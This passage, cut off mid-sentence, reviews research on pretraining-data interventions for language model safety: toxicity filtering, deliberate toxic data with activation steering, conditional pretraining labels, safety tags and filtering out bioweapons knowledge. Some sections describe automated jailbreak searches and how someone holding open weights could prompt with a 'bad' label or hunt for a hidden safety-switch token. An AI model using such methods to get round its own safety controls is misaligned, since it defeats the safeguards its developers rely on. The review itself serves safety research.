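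Their experiments either fine-tuned GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on non-toxic comments or controlled its output at run time. They did not filter pretraining data. One run-time method raised perplexity on harmless tweets by a factor of 2.1 for those in White-aligned English and 4.3 for those that mentioned minority identities. All the methods relied on the same labelled comments, and a pretraining filter built from such labels would have the same bias against text that mentions minorities. Word lists can also have this bias. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) cites earlier work that linked the filtering of the C4 dataset to a loss of terms for vulnerable groups.

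A biased classifier also makes it harder to measure success. Welbl and colleagues asked people to rate text from their most heavily detoxified models, and the raters found most of the text that Perspective had scored as very likely toxic to be harmless. Of the outputs scoring above 0.5 from the most strictly filtered model, 30.2 per cent contained the word "gay". Lowering the score further may therefore teach a model to avoid certain subjects rather than insults.

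Still, removing toxic text can reduce prejudice against the same groups. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) reports that removing the toxic sentences, 3.39 per cent of the total, from a small training corpus significantly reduced measured social bias. Removing the same number of non-toxic sentences hurt performance equally but did not reduce bias as much. A filtered model may thus stereotype a group less but also write about it less well.

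### Producing insults and recognising them

Content moderators need a model that recognises abuse, but filtering abuse out of the training corpus removes examples the model could learn from. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) measured how well models with 1.5 billion parameters avoided generating toxic text and how well they recognised it. They fine-tuned each model on labelled examples before testing recognition, so any difference between models in that test remained after the extra training.

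In a version of C4 without the word-list cleaning, removing documents that scored above 0.5 for toxicity left 76 per cent of the text. Toxic generation fell by 35 per cent relative to the unfiltered model, and recognition of toxicity by only 1.8 per cent. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 left 61 per cent of the text and cut toxic generation by 52 per cent, but recognition fell by 5.2 per cent. On the hardest of the four recognition tests, accuracy dropped from 84.2 to 75.6 per cent. The stricter threshold therefore reduced recognition more for each percentage point cut from toxic generation.

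Filtering with a word list removed about as much text as the classifier did at the 0.5 threshold and hurt recognition equally, but it reduced toxic generation less, by 26 per cent. Longpre and colleagues also did the reverse, removing the 8 per cent of documents with the lowest toxicity scores. Recognition improved by 1.4 per cent, and toxic generation rose by 16 per cent.

Toxicity filtering at the 0.5 threshold also lowered question answering scores by an average of 2.0 per cent, possibly just because the models had less text to train on. Filtering for quality improved question answering and recognition but made the models more likely to write toxic text, perhaps partly because books, which quality classifiers rate highly, contain a lot of profanity and sex. A developer who filters a corpus for quality could therefore unintentionally make the base model more toxic.

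Longpre and colleagues concluded that developers should prioritise a model's ability to recognise toxic text during pretraining, because other methods can reduce toxic output later. They did not test whether those methods work better on a model trained on more toxic text.

### Adding toxic text on purpose

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran that test in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They pretrained a series of Olmo-1B models, a fully open design with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of C4 plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The 4chan share rose from 0 to 25 per cent in five-point steps, and the total rose from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. Because the amount of C4 was fixed, no model lost clean data to make room for toxic data. The team trained each mixture twice from different random starting points.

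Li and colleagues then tried several ways to make each model less toxic. The main one was activation steering, which changes a model's activations (the numbers it computes on the way to a prediction) while it runs. Olmo-1B has 384 attention heads, components that pass information between positions in the text. For each head, they trained a probe, a simple classifier, to tell toxic from harmless text using only that head's activations. Steering pushes the activations of the 30 heads with the most accurate probes away from the toxic side, with a strength that the user sets.

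The table compares the model trained without 4chan text with the one trained on 10 per cent 4chan text. Toxicity is scored from 0 to 100. ToxiGen is a set of prompts about 13 demographic groups, and RTP stands for RealToxicityPrompts. DPO, or direct preference optimisation, trains a model to favour the better of two answers. The loss on ordinary web text shows how much each method harms the model's general performance.

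| Method | ToxiGen, 0% | ToxiGen, 10% | RTP, 0% | RTP, 10% | Loss, 0% | Loss, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 | 31.15 | 46.08 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.12 | 29.07 | 31.00 | 24.84 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 | 24.83 | 20.09 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.31 | 8.19 | 20.41 | 14.28 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.63 | 13.33 | 7.11 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
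| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.27 | 37.62 | 28.00 | 25.78 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.86 | 27.45 | 29.67 | 13.02 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

Without any control, the model trained partly on 4chan text was more toxic on both tests than the model trained only on C4, but it was less toxic under every form of control. With steering, toxicity fell as the share of 4chan text rose to 10 per cent. It increased at higher shares but stayed below that of the C4-only model. With weak steering, the 10 per cent model also did better than two methods that label toxic text in the corpus instead of removing it.

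The lowest toxicity figures are the least useful because they came with a high loss. Strong steering cut ToxiGen toxicity to 2.63, but at a loss of 3.23 the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 25 equally likely tokens, up from 14 before steering. Comparing models with similar losses is fairer. The 10 per cent model under medium steering (loss 2.85) was less than half as toxic on ToxiGen as the C4 model under strong steering (loss 2.88), but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts. The 10 per cent model's advantage is clearer under weak steering, where it was less toxic on both tests than the C4 model under medium steering and had a lower loss.

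### Why a rare concept may be hard to steer

Li and colleagues explain the result by how networks store concepts. A network seems to represent many concepts as directions in the space of its activations. If it has more concepts than dimensions, the directions cannot all be at right angles, so some of them overlap. Let $v_{\text{tox}}$ be the direction for toxicity and $v_j$ the direction for some other concept, both of length one. Steering subtracts $\lambda v_{\text{tox}}$ from the activations, which shifts them along the other direction by $-\lambda\,(v_{\text{tox}}\cdot v_j)$. If the overlap is 0.8, a push of 10 units against toxicity also moves the other concept by 8. Li and colleagues call the largest overlap the concept's entanglement:

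$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{tox}} = \max_{j \neq \text{tox}} |v_{\text{tox}} \cdot v_j|$$

One experiment tested how entanglement depends on data by training tiny networks on sequences from three artificial sources. The networks had to represent twelve patterns in four dimensions, where the largest overlap between patterns cannot be below 0.43. The common patterns had an entanglement of about 0.8. Patterns from a source that supplied little data were more entangled, but the difference shrank as the source's share grew. By analogy, a model trained on little abusive text may represent toxicity in almost the same way as something unrelated and common, so that steering hard against toxicity disrupts the other thing too.

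The evidence that this happens in Olmo-1B is indirect, because Li and colleagues measured how well the probes worked there, not how much concepts overlapped. Average probe accuracy was 0.67 to 1.18 points higher (95 per cent confidence interval) in the model with 25 per cent 4chan text than in the one with none. More of its heads also reached high accuracy, which should help a method that acts only on the best heads. But recognition of toxic text kept improving up to 25 per cent, while steering worked best at 10 per cent, so a clearer internal concept of toxicity cannot be the whole explanation.

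The losses in the table also fit poorly with the entanglement account. If a concept is less entangled, a push of a given size should do less damage elsewhere. But at the same strength setting, strong steering raised the loss by 0.61 in the 10 per cent model and by 0.28 in the C4 model. This does not refute the account, because the same setting may not produce pushes of equal size in the two models, but it is a reason to measure the overlaps directly.

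Another possibility is that 4chan text is easy to tell apart from everything else. Nearly all the added abuse came from one forum with its own slang and subjects, so the earlier picture of a model as a mixture of two writers fits this experiment unusually well. Steering against toxicity may then largely mean steering away from 4chan. A model trained on abuse scattered through ordinary web pages, novels and comment sections might not learn a direction that works as well for steering.

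### How far the result reaches

The models were small and had little training. They answered 31 to 33 per cent of questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25 per cent. Li and colleagues say that the best share of toxic text has to be found by experiment, and nothing in their results suggests that 10 per cent would be right for a model trained on a thousand times as much text. The absolute amount of toxic text may matter more than its share, in which case the huge datasets used to train commercial models could already contain enough of it.

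Their test against deliberate attack was less conclusive. For 200 harmful requests, they searched automatically for prompts that would make the models comply. Without steering, the attack succeeded about 80 per cent of the time on both models. With strong steering, it succeeded on 46 per cent of requests for the C4 model and 38.5 per cent for the 10 per cent model, a difference of 15 requests that could be due to chance.

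The older results of Welbl and colleagues may be compatible with the reversal, even though filtering made their steered models less toxic. They too combined data filtering with a method that steers activations. On toxic prompts, the steered standard model produced at least one toxic continuation in 76 per cent of cases, against 37 per cent for the steered model with the strictest filter. Both groups started from C4. Welbl and colleagues removed toxic text from it and Li and colleagues added more, and both ended up with less toxic steered models. C4 may contain enough abuse to teach rudeness but too little for the model to represent it separately, though this is only a conjecture because the steering methods differed.

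Later work offers only indirect evidence. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) trained 3-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens, of which a classifier marked 5.5 per cent as harmful. One version excluded the harmful documents from the training loss. Others kept them and added short comments, in the voice of an assistant with good values, to these documents and to an equal amount of harmless text. After identical post-training, the models with comments resisted jailbreaks better than both the filtered model and one trained on the plain corpus. So a larger model can be made safer while keeping harmful text in its training data. The comments may explain the whole improvement, though, because the filtered model was trained without them.

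*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) says its findings are consistent with the idea that toxic text helps a model learn what to avoid, but its experiments varied text about AI systems rather than abusive text. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) discusses the same idea as a possible reason filtering seems to protect against unwanted scientific knowledge more durably than against toxicity.

*IF-GUIDE* (2025) describes a method that estimates how much each training token contributes to a model's toxicity and suppresses the worst ones during training. In the best cases, the resulting model was a tenth as toxic as an uncensored one and a third as toxic as models treated with methods such as DPO. The method changes the training objective as well as selecting text, so it is more than a filter, but it shows that acting on the data can reduce toxicity more than at least some later corrections.

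Rewriting toxic pages is a compromise between keeping and removing them. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) reports that rewriting toxic passages in the training text cut GPT2-XL's probability of toxic output from 0.42 to 0.18. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) describes rewriting message pairs from the same 4chan collection that Li and colleagues used, until they scored as less toxic than conversations generated by a commercial model. If Li and colleagues are right about the mechanism, rewriting has a drawback, because it removes the examples from which a model would learn to represent abuse.

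### When the ranking reverses

Let $b$ be the toxicity of the base model and $s$ the fraction that remains after post-training or steering, so that the final toxicity is $b \times s$. Filtering the corpus lowers $b$, but Li and colleagues claim that it can also raise $s$. A cleaner corpus stops being the better choice once $s$ rises by as large a factor as $b$ falls.

On ToxiGen, adding 10 per cent 4chan text multiplied the starting toxicity, $b$, by 1.2, but the model trained with that text ended up less toxic than the C4 model after each of three interventions. Weak steering left 88 per cent of the toxicity in the C4 model and 33 per cent in the 4chan model. DPO left 94 and 55 per cent, and supervised fine-tuning left 95 and 76 per cent, only just enough to reverse the order. In the experiment by Welbl and colleagues, the strictest filter roughly halved $b$ on toxic prompts but hardly changed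 the share of toxicity left, $s$, which was 87 per cent without the filter and 90 per cent with it, so the filtered model remained less toxic.

A base model with no controls has $s = 1$, so only $b$ matters. Training on cleaner text produced a less toxic base model in all four pretraining studies that measured this, including those by Ngo and colleagues and Li and colleagues. Filtering can therefore meet a requirement on average toxicity for ordinary prompts, if the tolerance is not too small and the developer accepts some loss of general ability and of fluency in writing about minority groups. It falls far short of meeting the same requirement for hostile prompts.

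A developer who will also post-train or steer the model should compare finished models trained with different amounts of abusive text, and may get better results by keeping some of it in the training data. That choice depends on the post-training or steering staying in place, which the developer cannot ensure once the parameters are public.

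## Labelling unwanted text instead of removing it

Filtering toxic text makes a base model more polite, but it also removes examples from which the model could learn to recognise abuse. Conditional pretraining keeps those examples. The developer labels the unwanted text, trains the model on everything, and then prompts the finished model for acceptable text. The labels come from the same scorers that a filter would use, so they contain the same mistakes about dialect and identity words.

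### How conditional pretraining works

Labelling training text is an older practice than chat assistants. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) describes CTRL, a 2019 model whose developers reserved a token for each source of training text, such as Wikipedia, and put it in front of every example from that source. A user who starts a prompt with one of these control codes gets text of the matching kind. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* uses the same method with labels that record judgements about the text itself.

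Suppose a forum page about a bicycle brake contains helpful sentences and an insult. An automatic scorer would mark the helpful sentences "good" and the insult "bad". The network learns to predict the whole page, including the markers, and at run time it generates text starting from the "good" marker.

Labelling sentences worked substantially better than labelling whole documents, which had been the usual practice. A single label for the forum page would have to mark either the advice about brakes as unwanted or the insult as acceptable. Sentence labels also preserve any polite reply to the insult, which would be deleted if a document filter rejected the page.

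With one label per document, a perfect learner prompted with the good marker produces $p(x \mid \text{good})$, the same distribution it would have learned from a perfectly filtered corpus. Labels can therefore beat a filter only because real networks are imperfect. A real network also learns grammar and facts from the bad text, and its developer doesn't need to repeat the good text to make up for what a filter would have removed.

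### Six ways to use the same scores

The study compared conditional training with five other ways of training on scored text. Let $x^i$ be the $i$-th segment of a document, $R(x^i)$ its score (higher is better), and $\ell_i = -\log p_\theta(x^i \mid \text{earlier text})$ its ordinary loss.

- Plain likelihood adds up the $\ell_i$ and ignores the scores.
- Filtering drops every document whose average score is below a threshold and repeats the rest until the model has read the same number of tokens.
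- Conditional training uses the ordinary loss on the text with its markers.
- Unlikelihood training treats good segments normally. For bad ones it replaces $\ell_i$ with $-\alpha\sum_j \log\big(1 - p_\theta(x^i_j \mid \text{earlier text})\big)$, which pushes down the probability of each token $x^i_j$. The constant $\alpha$ sets how hard it pushes.
- Reward-weighted regression multiplies $\ell_i$ by $e^{R(x^i)/\beta}$, the weight that makes reweighting equivalent to reward training for an ideal learner.
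- Advantage-weighted regression first subtracts the score that the network expects at that point, so a segment gains weight only by beating expectations.

The team tested three requirements. The model should avoid toxic text, as measured by a classifier called Detoxify. It should not reveal personal information, which a program called Scrubadub counted by looking for names, addresses, phone numbers and similar items. Its Python code should follow PEP 8, the language's style guide, as measured by an automatic checker.

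Every model had 124 million parameters and was trained on 3.32 billion tokens, from either 1.95 million documents in the Pile, an open text collection, or 1.5 million Python files. A sentence was labelled bad if it contained any personal information, and a line of code was labelled bad if it contained any style violation. For toxicity, a sentence was labelled good only if Detoxify put its chance of being toxic below about 0.06 per cent.

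### Where labels won and where filtering won

The team sampled 4,096 texts from each model without a prompt and scored them with the same tools used to score the training data. Average toxicity was 0.0141 for the plain model and 0.0011 for the conditional one, about a thirteenth as much. The conditional model's toxicity was still falling when training ended. Because Detoxify was used for both the labels and the test, the lower average could mean that the text is less toxic or only that Detoxify rates it as less toxic.

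Conditional training also gave the best score for personal information. Filtering came second on both of these requirements and first on code style. But on personal information and code, the filtered models' output differed most from that of GPT-3 or its coding version, which the team used as references for general ability.

That measure favours models trained in the same way as GPT-3, and a practical programming test gave the opposite result. On HumanEval, which runs short programs written by the model, only filtering matched the plain model when each model had 100 attempts at a problem. Conditional training did no better there than filtering or the two weighted methods. Simple filtering may therefore be the better choice for a requirement about code.

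The table gives average scores on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, after the team fine-tuned each model on them. A network with no pretraining scored 53.4.

| Training objective | Toxicity models | Personal-information models |
|---|---|---|
| Plain likelihood | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Conditional training | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Filtering | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood | 68.8 | 72.9 |
| Advantage-weighted regression | 66.0 | 72.7 |
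| Reward-weighted regression | 58.2 | 70.1 |

The two weighted methods improved behaviour only slightly on all three requirements, despite the equivalence between reweighting and reward training. The settings explain much of this. In the toxicity experiment, the score was minus the probability of toxicity, so it lay between −1 and 0. With $\beta$ set to 1, the weights ranged from 1 down to $e^{-1}$, or 0.37, so even the most toxic sentence in the corpus counted more than a third as much as a harmless one. Filtering, which gives unwanted documents a weight of zero, did far better.

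The weighted toxicity models may have scored low on GLUE because they trained in batches sixteen times as large as the other models' and so received a sixteenth as many updates. For personal information, where the batches were the usual size, both weighted methods scored close to the rest.

### Prompts written to provoke

The team also searched for prompts that would make each model misbehave. In each round, they gave another language model four prompts, usually ones that had already worked well, and had it write twenty similar ones. The search ran for ten rounds, and the team repeated it ten times for each model and requirement.

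On toxicity and personal information, the conditional model's average score after ten rounds was up to ten times better than the plain model's. Unlikelihood training was the most robust method on toxicity and the least robust on personal information. Every model got worse from round to round, with no sign of levelling off.

The worst single prompts matter more for a requirement that must hold on every input. The most effective prompt against the plain model, a string of obscenities, drew replies with an average toxicity of 0.96, compared with 0.16 for the worst prompt found for the conditional model.

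For personal information, however, the conditional model had the higher worst-case rate. When prompted with a list of five email addresses, it produced 0.058 items per character, or roughly one every 17 characters. The plain model's worst prompt produced 0.036. Each model's prompts came from a separate search, and the plain model may never have been tested on such a list, so this does not prove that labels made the worst case worse. It does show that a model can still follow a strong enough pattern in the prompt when it starts from the good marker and the bad one is blocked.

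### Labels from the start or only at the end

To test whether labels are needed from the start, the team took models trained without labels on 50 or 90 per cent of the data and added labels for the rest. The score for personal information, where lower is better, was 0.0013 with labels throughout, 0.0018 with labels for only the second half, and 0.0023 with labels for only the last tenth. Neither late start matched labelling throughout, known as conditional pretraining, on any of the three requirements. Under hostile prompts about personal information, the model labelled throughout took ten rounds of attack to become as bad as a late-labelled one was after the first.

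Part of this gap comes from the setup. Adding two new markers to a trained network made its behaviour and ability noticeably worse for the first 100 million tokens, a third of the shorter run. But a tenth of the pretraining budget is already generous, since the instruction tuning the team cites used between 0.2 and 1.6 per cent.

The team left reinforcement learning out of the comparison because they could not get results from it that competed with supervised fine-tuning. Assistants today depend heavily on reinforcement learning, so the experiment supports adding labels early rather than late, but it does not show that early labels are better than modern post-training as a whole.

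### A tag for harmful passages

Google used this method in PaLM 2, its 2023 language model. According to *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, PaLM 2 got good results on toxicity with control labels on only a fraction of its pretraining data.

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, moved from rudeness to harm in general, with models of 1.7 billion parameters. They used one tag, which reads "potentially unsafe content", and scattered it through harmful passages at random positions amounting to 5 per cent of the length. Safe text never contained it. The model learned to predict the tag like any other token. For a perfect learner that has read the text $s$ so far,

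$$p(\text{tag next} \mid s) = 0.05 \times P(\text{harmful} \mid s)$$

The probability of the tag is thus a running estimate of how likely the text is to be part of a harmful passage, and the developer gets it without training a separate classifier.

Maini and colleagues use this estimate in Safe Beam Search. Ordinary beam search keeps several candidate texts and repeatedly extends the most probable ones. The safe version extends each candidate by several possible tokens, then checks how probable the tag is as the next token. It discards the half of the candidates where the tag is most probable and keeps the most probable texts from the rest.

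The cut is relative, so it keeps half the candidates even if all are harmful and discards half even if all are harmless. A fixed limit on the tag's probability would behave differently in both cases, and would let the developer refuse outright when no candidate was acceptable.

In one experiment, researchers compared tagging unwanted text during pretraining with tagging it only during instruction tuning. They then fine-tuned both models on school mathematics, which tends to weaken safety training, and sent them harmful requests. The attack success rate was about 8 per cent for the model pretrained on tagged text and about 30 per cent for the model that saw tags only during instruction tuning.

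This comparison probably overstates the benefit of early tagging. The 8 per cent matches the result for the complete method, which also rewrote harmful pages and added refusals and moral lessons, while the late-tagged model had ordinary pretraining. In a separate test, the rate was 20.0 per cent with those changes but no tag, and 38.8 per cent with the raw corpus. On these numbers, tagging in pretraining, together with the search, cut the rate from 20 to 8 per cent, and late tagging cut it from 39 to 30. Early tagging still had the larger effect, but it accounts for only part of the 22-point gap between the two models.

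They also tried tagging 3, 5 and 10 per cent of positions in harmful passages, and found 5 per cent safest. During post-training, they included a small share of tagged examples so that the model would keep interpreting the tag correctly.

A follow-up, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, trained models of the same size on 600 billion tokens and varied when the tags and the other additions began. Each model was trained only on safe text until then. With the tag-avoiding search, the model that had the additions from the start gave the safest answers to ordinary harmful requests, but it also refused slightly more harmless ones. A simple classifier using internal activations also separated safe from harmful text best in that model.

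Without the search, models were generally safer if they were trained only on safe text at first and the additions were introduced after 20 or 60 per cent of training. The same delay also gave better results when the search was used against an automated attack that appends an optimised string of characters to a request. The best time to introduce the additions therefore depended on whether the search was used at run time and on the type of attack. The delayed models were also trained on fewer tags, but safety did not simply rise or fall with the number of tags.

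### Labels in larger models

Most recent work on labels aims to train more capable models on the same text. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 8 billion parameters with each page's web domain placed before its text. At 1.6 billion parameters, the model trained with these labels matched one trained without them on 50% more text.

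Starting a prompt with Wikipedia's address also made the generated text less toxic, even in a model trained without labels, which had presumably seen such addresses in ordinary pages. The effect was stronger in the labelled model. On common-sense questions, the labelled model scored 54.7 per cent with no address, 53.6 per cent with 4chan's and 60.9 per cent with a trivia site's.

A model trained only on labelled text can come to depend on the labels. When Gao and colleagues labelled every training document and then tested without labels, the average score over ten tasks was 50.3, against 55.7 for ordinary training. Leaving the labels off for the last tenth of training raised it to 56.7. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) reports a related weakness in models trained on artificial grammars. Those trained with labels were worse at inferring the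 kind of text from a short prompt, but they caught up when prompts were longer.

A label's level of detail also matters. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) reports that web addresses sped up training while quality scores and topic labels did not. *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) attributes the quality scores' failure to rounding. With finely graded scores, a model of 1.5 billion parameters needed 60 billion tokens to match the performance of a model trained without labels on 100 billion. When the same scores were rounded to three levels, the model gained nothing. A two-valued label such as good or bad is therefore unlikely to make a model more capable, though it can still help control it.

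The largest experiments are in *Introspective X Training*, from Nvidia, with models of 7.5 to 12 billion parameters. A language model graded documents for qualities such as expertise and factual density, and the team turned the grades into five labels from low to high. With labels, a 7.5-billion-parameter model trained from scratch averaged 48.7 on eight benchmarks, compared with 43.1 without them. In another run, labelling only the mathematics and code, which made up 15 per cent of the data, worked as well on average as labelling everything. The advantage largely disappeared when the team left the label out at run time.

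Nvidia's figure of 18 trillion tokens covers only the model's initial training, before labels were introduced in further training on at most about 34 billion tokens. The further training lowered the model's score on GSM8K, a test of school maths problems, from 92.1 to 87.5 with labels and to 78.3 without them. Labels limited the loss on that test and produced a clear gain on one of two programming tests, from 59.0 to 70.0. These benchmarks all measure ability, so they don't show whether a label for harmful text would control a model of this size as well as it controls one with 124 million parameters.

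### Who chooses the label

A model trained on labelled text behaves well only when it is given the good label. On a developer's own service, software can easily add that label to every request and block the bad one. Ending training with unlabelled text, as in the experiments with web addresses, lets the model perform well without a label, but the label controls the output only when the prompt includes it. Without a label, an ideal learner writes like the whole corpus, including the unwanted text.

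Once a model's parameters are public, anyone can start a generation with the marker for bad text. Suppose that 5 per cent of the training documents are bad. A perfect learner trained without labels would write bad text 5 per cent of the time, but one trained with labels would do so every time it was given the bad marker. The attacker would need no clever prompt or fine-tuning. Filtering out the bad documents would at least force the attacker to supply the missing material.

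Hiding the label is weak protection. *Efficient Switchable Safety Control in LLMs via Magic-Token-Guided Co-Training* (Si, Sun and colleagues, 2025) deliberately builds such a switch during post-training, using a "magic token" in the system prompt to select the model's safety mode. An operator can keep the token private on its own servers, but cannot stop someone who has the model's parameters from looking for it. Unlabelled training at the end doesn't erase what a label has taught either. Gao and colleagues left the final tenth of training unlabelled and could still steer their model with web addresses afterwards.

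### Asking for more than the data contain

A label selects among behaviours that the corpus already shows. In the earlier example, the corpus held 40 continuations of a request for a taunt, of which 30 were rude, 8 changed the subject and 2 refused. If a scorer labels the ten that are not rude as good, a perfect learner prompted with the "good" label refuses 20 per cent of the time, as it would if the rude ones had been filtered out. Getting refusals in 95 per cent of cases would take a separate label for refusals, or more refusals in the corpus.

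If all 40 replies had been rude, the good marker would never have appeared after that request, and labelling would leave the same gap as filtering. The same happens with graded labels when a user asks for a grade above any in the training data. A network may extrapolate sensibly from the lower grades, but its training does not guarantee this.

In reinforcement learning, return-conditioned learning trains a model on recorded behaviour labelled with the reward it earned, and the user then asks for a high reward. A known limit is that asking for better behaviour than any on record may not produce it. Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022) studied when the approach works.

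Even a reward that appears in the data can mislead a model if luck helped to earn it. Suppose one choice always earns 1 point, while another earns 10 points a tenth of the time and loses 5 points otherwise. The second choice loses 3.5 points on average, but every record labelled with 10 points shows that choice, so a model asked for 10 points makes it every time.

This problem affects labels that record what happened after the text was written, but not labels for toxicity or code style, which depend only on the text itself. If a curator marked investment advice as good whenever the price later rose, the model would learn to write like people who had been lucky. Korbak, who led the 2023 experiments, concludes in his thesis that methods of this kind are "far from being satisfactory solutions" to the problem of aligning even current models.

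## Keeping dangerous knowledge out

A developer worried about weapons wants a model that never learned the relevant science, so that even a successful jailbreak reveals nothing useful. Filtering dangerous text out of the training data serves this aim better than labelling it, which would leave the knowledge in the model for anyone who supplied the right label. Filtering also works better for this than for keeping a model polite, since stray examples teach rudeness more easily than laboratory technique. However, models can infer some missing facts from the remaining data.

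### A harmless stand-in for dangerous biology

The most detailed public test is *Deep Ignorance*, by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and EleutherAI, a group that trains and studies open-weight models. They measured knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public test of 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology that someone would need to know before attempting anything dangerous. Because the answers are harmless in themselves, the team could publish its models and results in detail, which would have been reckless with real weapons knowledge. It still withheld the text that its filters removed.

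Using WMDP as a stand-in makes filtering easier than it would be in practice. WMDP comes with 24,453 scientific papers labelled as containing the relevant knowledge, including papers its makers used to write the questions. The team built its filter from these papers, so the filter closely matched the test's subject. A developer trying to remove real hazards would rarely have such well-matched examples.

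Many of the questions were also easy to guess. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. To find the guessable questions, the team showed three other language models the four possible answers without the question. All three chose correctly on 405 questions, almost a third of the test. The team removed these, which left 868.

A second version of the test hides the options. For each possible answer $a$ to a question $q$, the team computed the model's average log-probability per token,

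$$s(a) = \frac{1}{|a|}\sum_{t=1}^{|a|} \log p_\theta(a_t \mid q, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1})$$

and counted the answer with the highest $s(a)$ as the model's choice. Here $|a|$ is the number of tokens in the answer, and dividing by it stops short answers from winning merely because they are short. The model never sees the options side by side, so it cannot reach the answer by eliminating the others.

### A word list followed by a classifier

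The filter's first stage checked each document against a list of 6,178 specialist terms, which a language model had extracted from the labelled papers. A document containing two or more of the terms failed this stage. The team kept a term only if at least 40 per cent of its appearances were in the labelled papers rather than in general biology, but the list still included terms as ordinary as "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine".

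In the second stage, a small classifier checked the documents that had failed the word search and restored those it classed as harmless. The word search took almost no computation and cleared more than nine-tenths of the documents, so the classifier had few to check. The most compute-intensive version of the filter took 0.83 per cent as much computation to build and run as the model took to train.

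The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining with extra science and instructions. The "strong" filter used only the word list, and removed 8.42 per cent of pretraining documents and 9.36 per cent of midtraining documents. The "weak" filter did the same in pretraining but added the classifier in midtraining, where it removed 4.96 per cent of documents. The team repeated a little of the remaining text for the filtered models so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

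| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, all questions | 52.79% | 39.91% | 41.16% |
| Biology, guessable questions | 73.33% | 49.14% | 56.79% |
| Biology, remaining questions | 43.20% | 34.68% | 33.87% |
| Biology, options hidden | 36.34% | 24.44% | 26.77% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 44.92% | 43.21% | 44.82% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.05% | 55.53% | 57.88% |

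The strongly filtered model did no better than chance when the answer options were hidden. With the options visible and the guessable questions removed, both filtered models kept about half of the unfiltered model's lead over chance. They may have retained some of the unwanted knowledge, or they may have used general biology to rule out wrong answers. Hiding the options also made the test harder, which explains part of the difference between the two versions. The unfiltered model scored only 11 points above chance with the options hidden.

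Filtered models might have scored lower simply because they had seen fewer multiple-choice questions. To check this, the team trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on almost 99,000 practice questions, using the word list to remove relevant biology. Both improved by about two points, so the gap between them did not change.

Filtering barely reduced general ability. The model trained with the weak filter has a higher average than the unfiltered model almost entirely because it scored 7 points higher on LAMBADA, which tests predicting a passage's last word. Removing virology probably did not cause this gain, so it may be chance variation between training runs. On the other three tests, the two models' averages differed by about a tenth of a point.

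The word list probably removed far more than it needed to. With a stricter threshold, the classifier would have removed only 0.94 per cent of pretraining documents, about a ninth as many. Because the excess removal did so little damage, the team concluded in its summary of *Deep Ignorance* that filtering too little is a more common problem than filtering too much. That holds for general users, but a vaccine researcher would want much of the knowledge that the filter removed, and the general tests barely measure that loss.

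Anthropic tried filtering its pretraining data for knowledge about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) compared six kinds of classifier. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large commercial model given a written definition of harmful content, was the most accurate but too expensive to run on a whole corpus. They instead used a much smaller model, fine-tuned for the task, that was nearly as accurate.

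Chen and colleagues also tried using Sonnet to double-check the documents that the small model had flagged. The model pretrained on the resulting data did slightly better on weapons questions than one trained without a filter. They suspect that their accuracy test was misleading because language models had written its documents, which differed from real pretraining text. A developer therefore cannot choose a filter by classifier accuracy alone, and may have to pretrain models to find out which filter works.

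Filtering with the small classifier alone lowered accuracy on weapons questions from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Chen and colleagues call this a 33 per cent reduction because it removes a third of the model's lead over random guessing, but the absolute drop is only about three points. Scores on harmless tests, including chemistry and biology, did not fall significantly. Chen and colleagues describe no correction for guessable questions. Always choosing the longest answer would earn 46 per cent on the biology part of WMDP, well above even the unfiltered model's score.

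### Filtering documents or single tokens

Harmless documents can contain dangerous sentences. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 learned some basic French even though its developers had trained it on English pages, because a few of those pages contained short French quotations. In Rathi and Radford's own dataset of educational web pages, about 77 per cent of documents contained some medical tokens. Their document classifier marked 18 per cent of documents as medical, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical. Removing those documents therefore discarded as much harmless text as medical text, and still missed medical passages in other documents.

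They used medicine as the unwanted subject and biology as the closely related subject to preserve. They chose medicine because the models they could afford to train, which had 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too weak to have dangerous abilities.

Labelling individual tokens takes more work than labelling documents. Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations down into features that people can often interpret, and selected 600 medical features. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens with weaker activations, so that it covered the whole phrase "insert the catheter" rather than only its last word. They trained a small classifier to reproduce these labels across the whole corpus. The classifier used the text on both sides of each token, since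 a word such as "virus" may belong to medicine or to computing.

Their main measure is a slowdown in computing terms. Suppose that a model trained on filtered text with an amount of computation $C_f$ reaches some loss on medical text, and that a model trained on unfiltered text needs only $C_b$ to reach the same loss. The slowdown is

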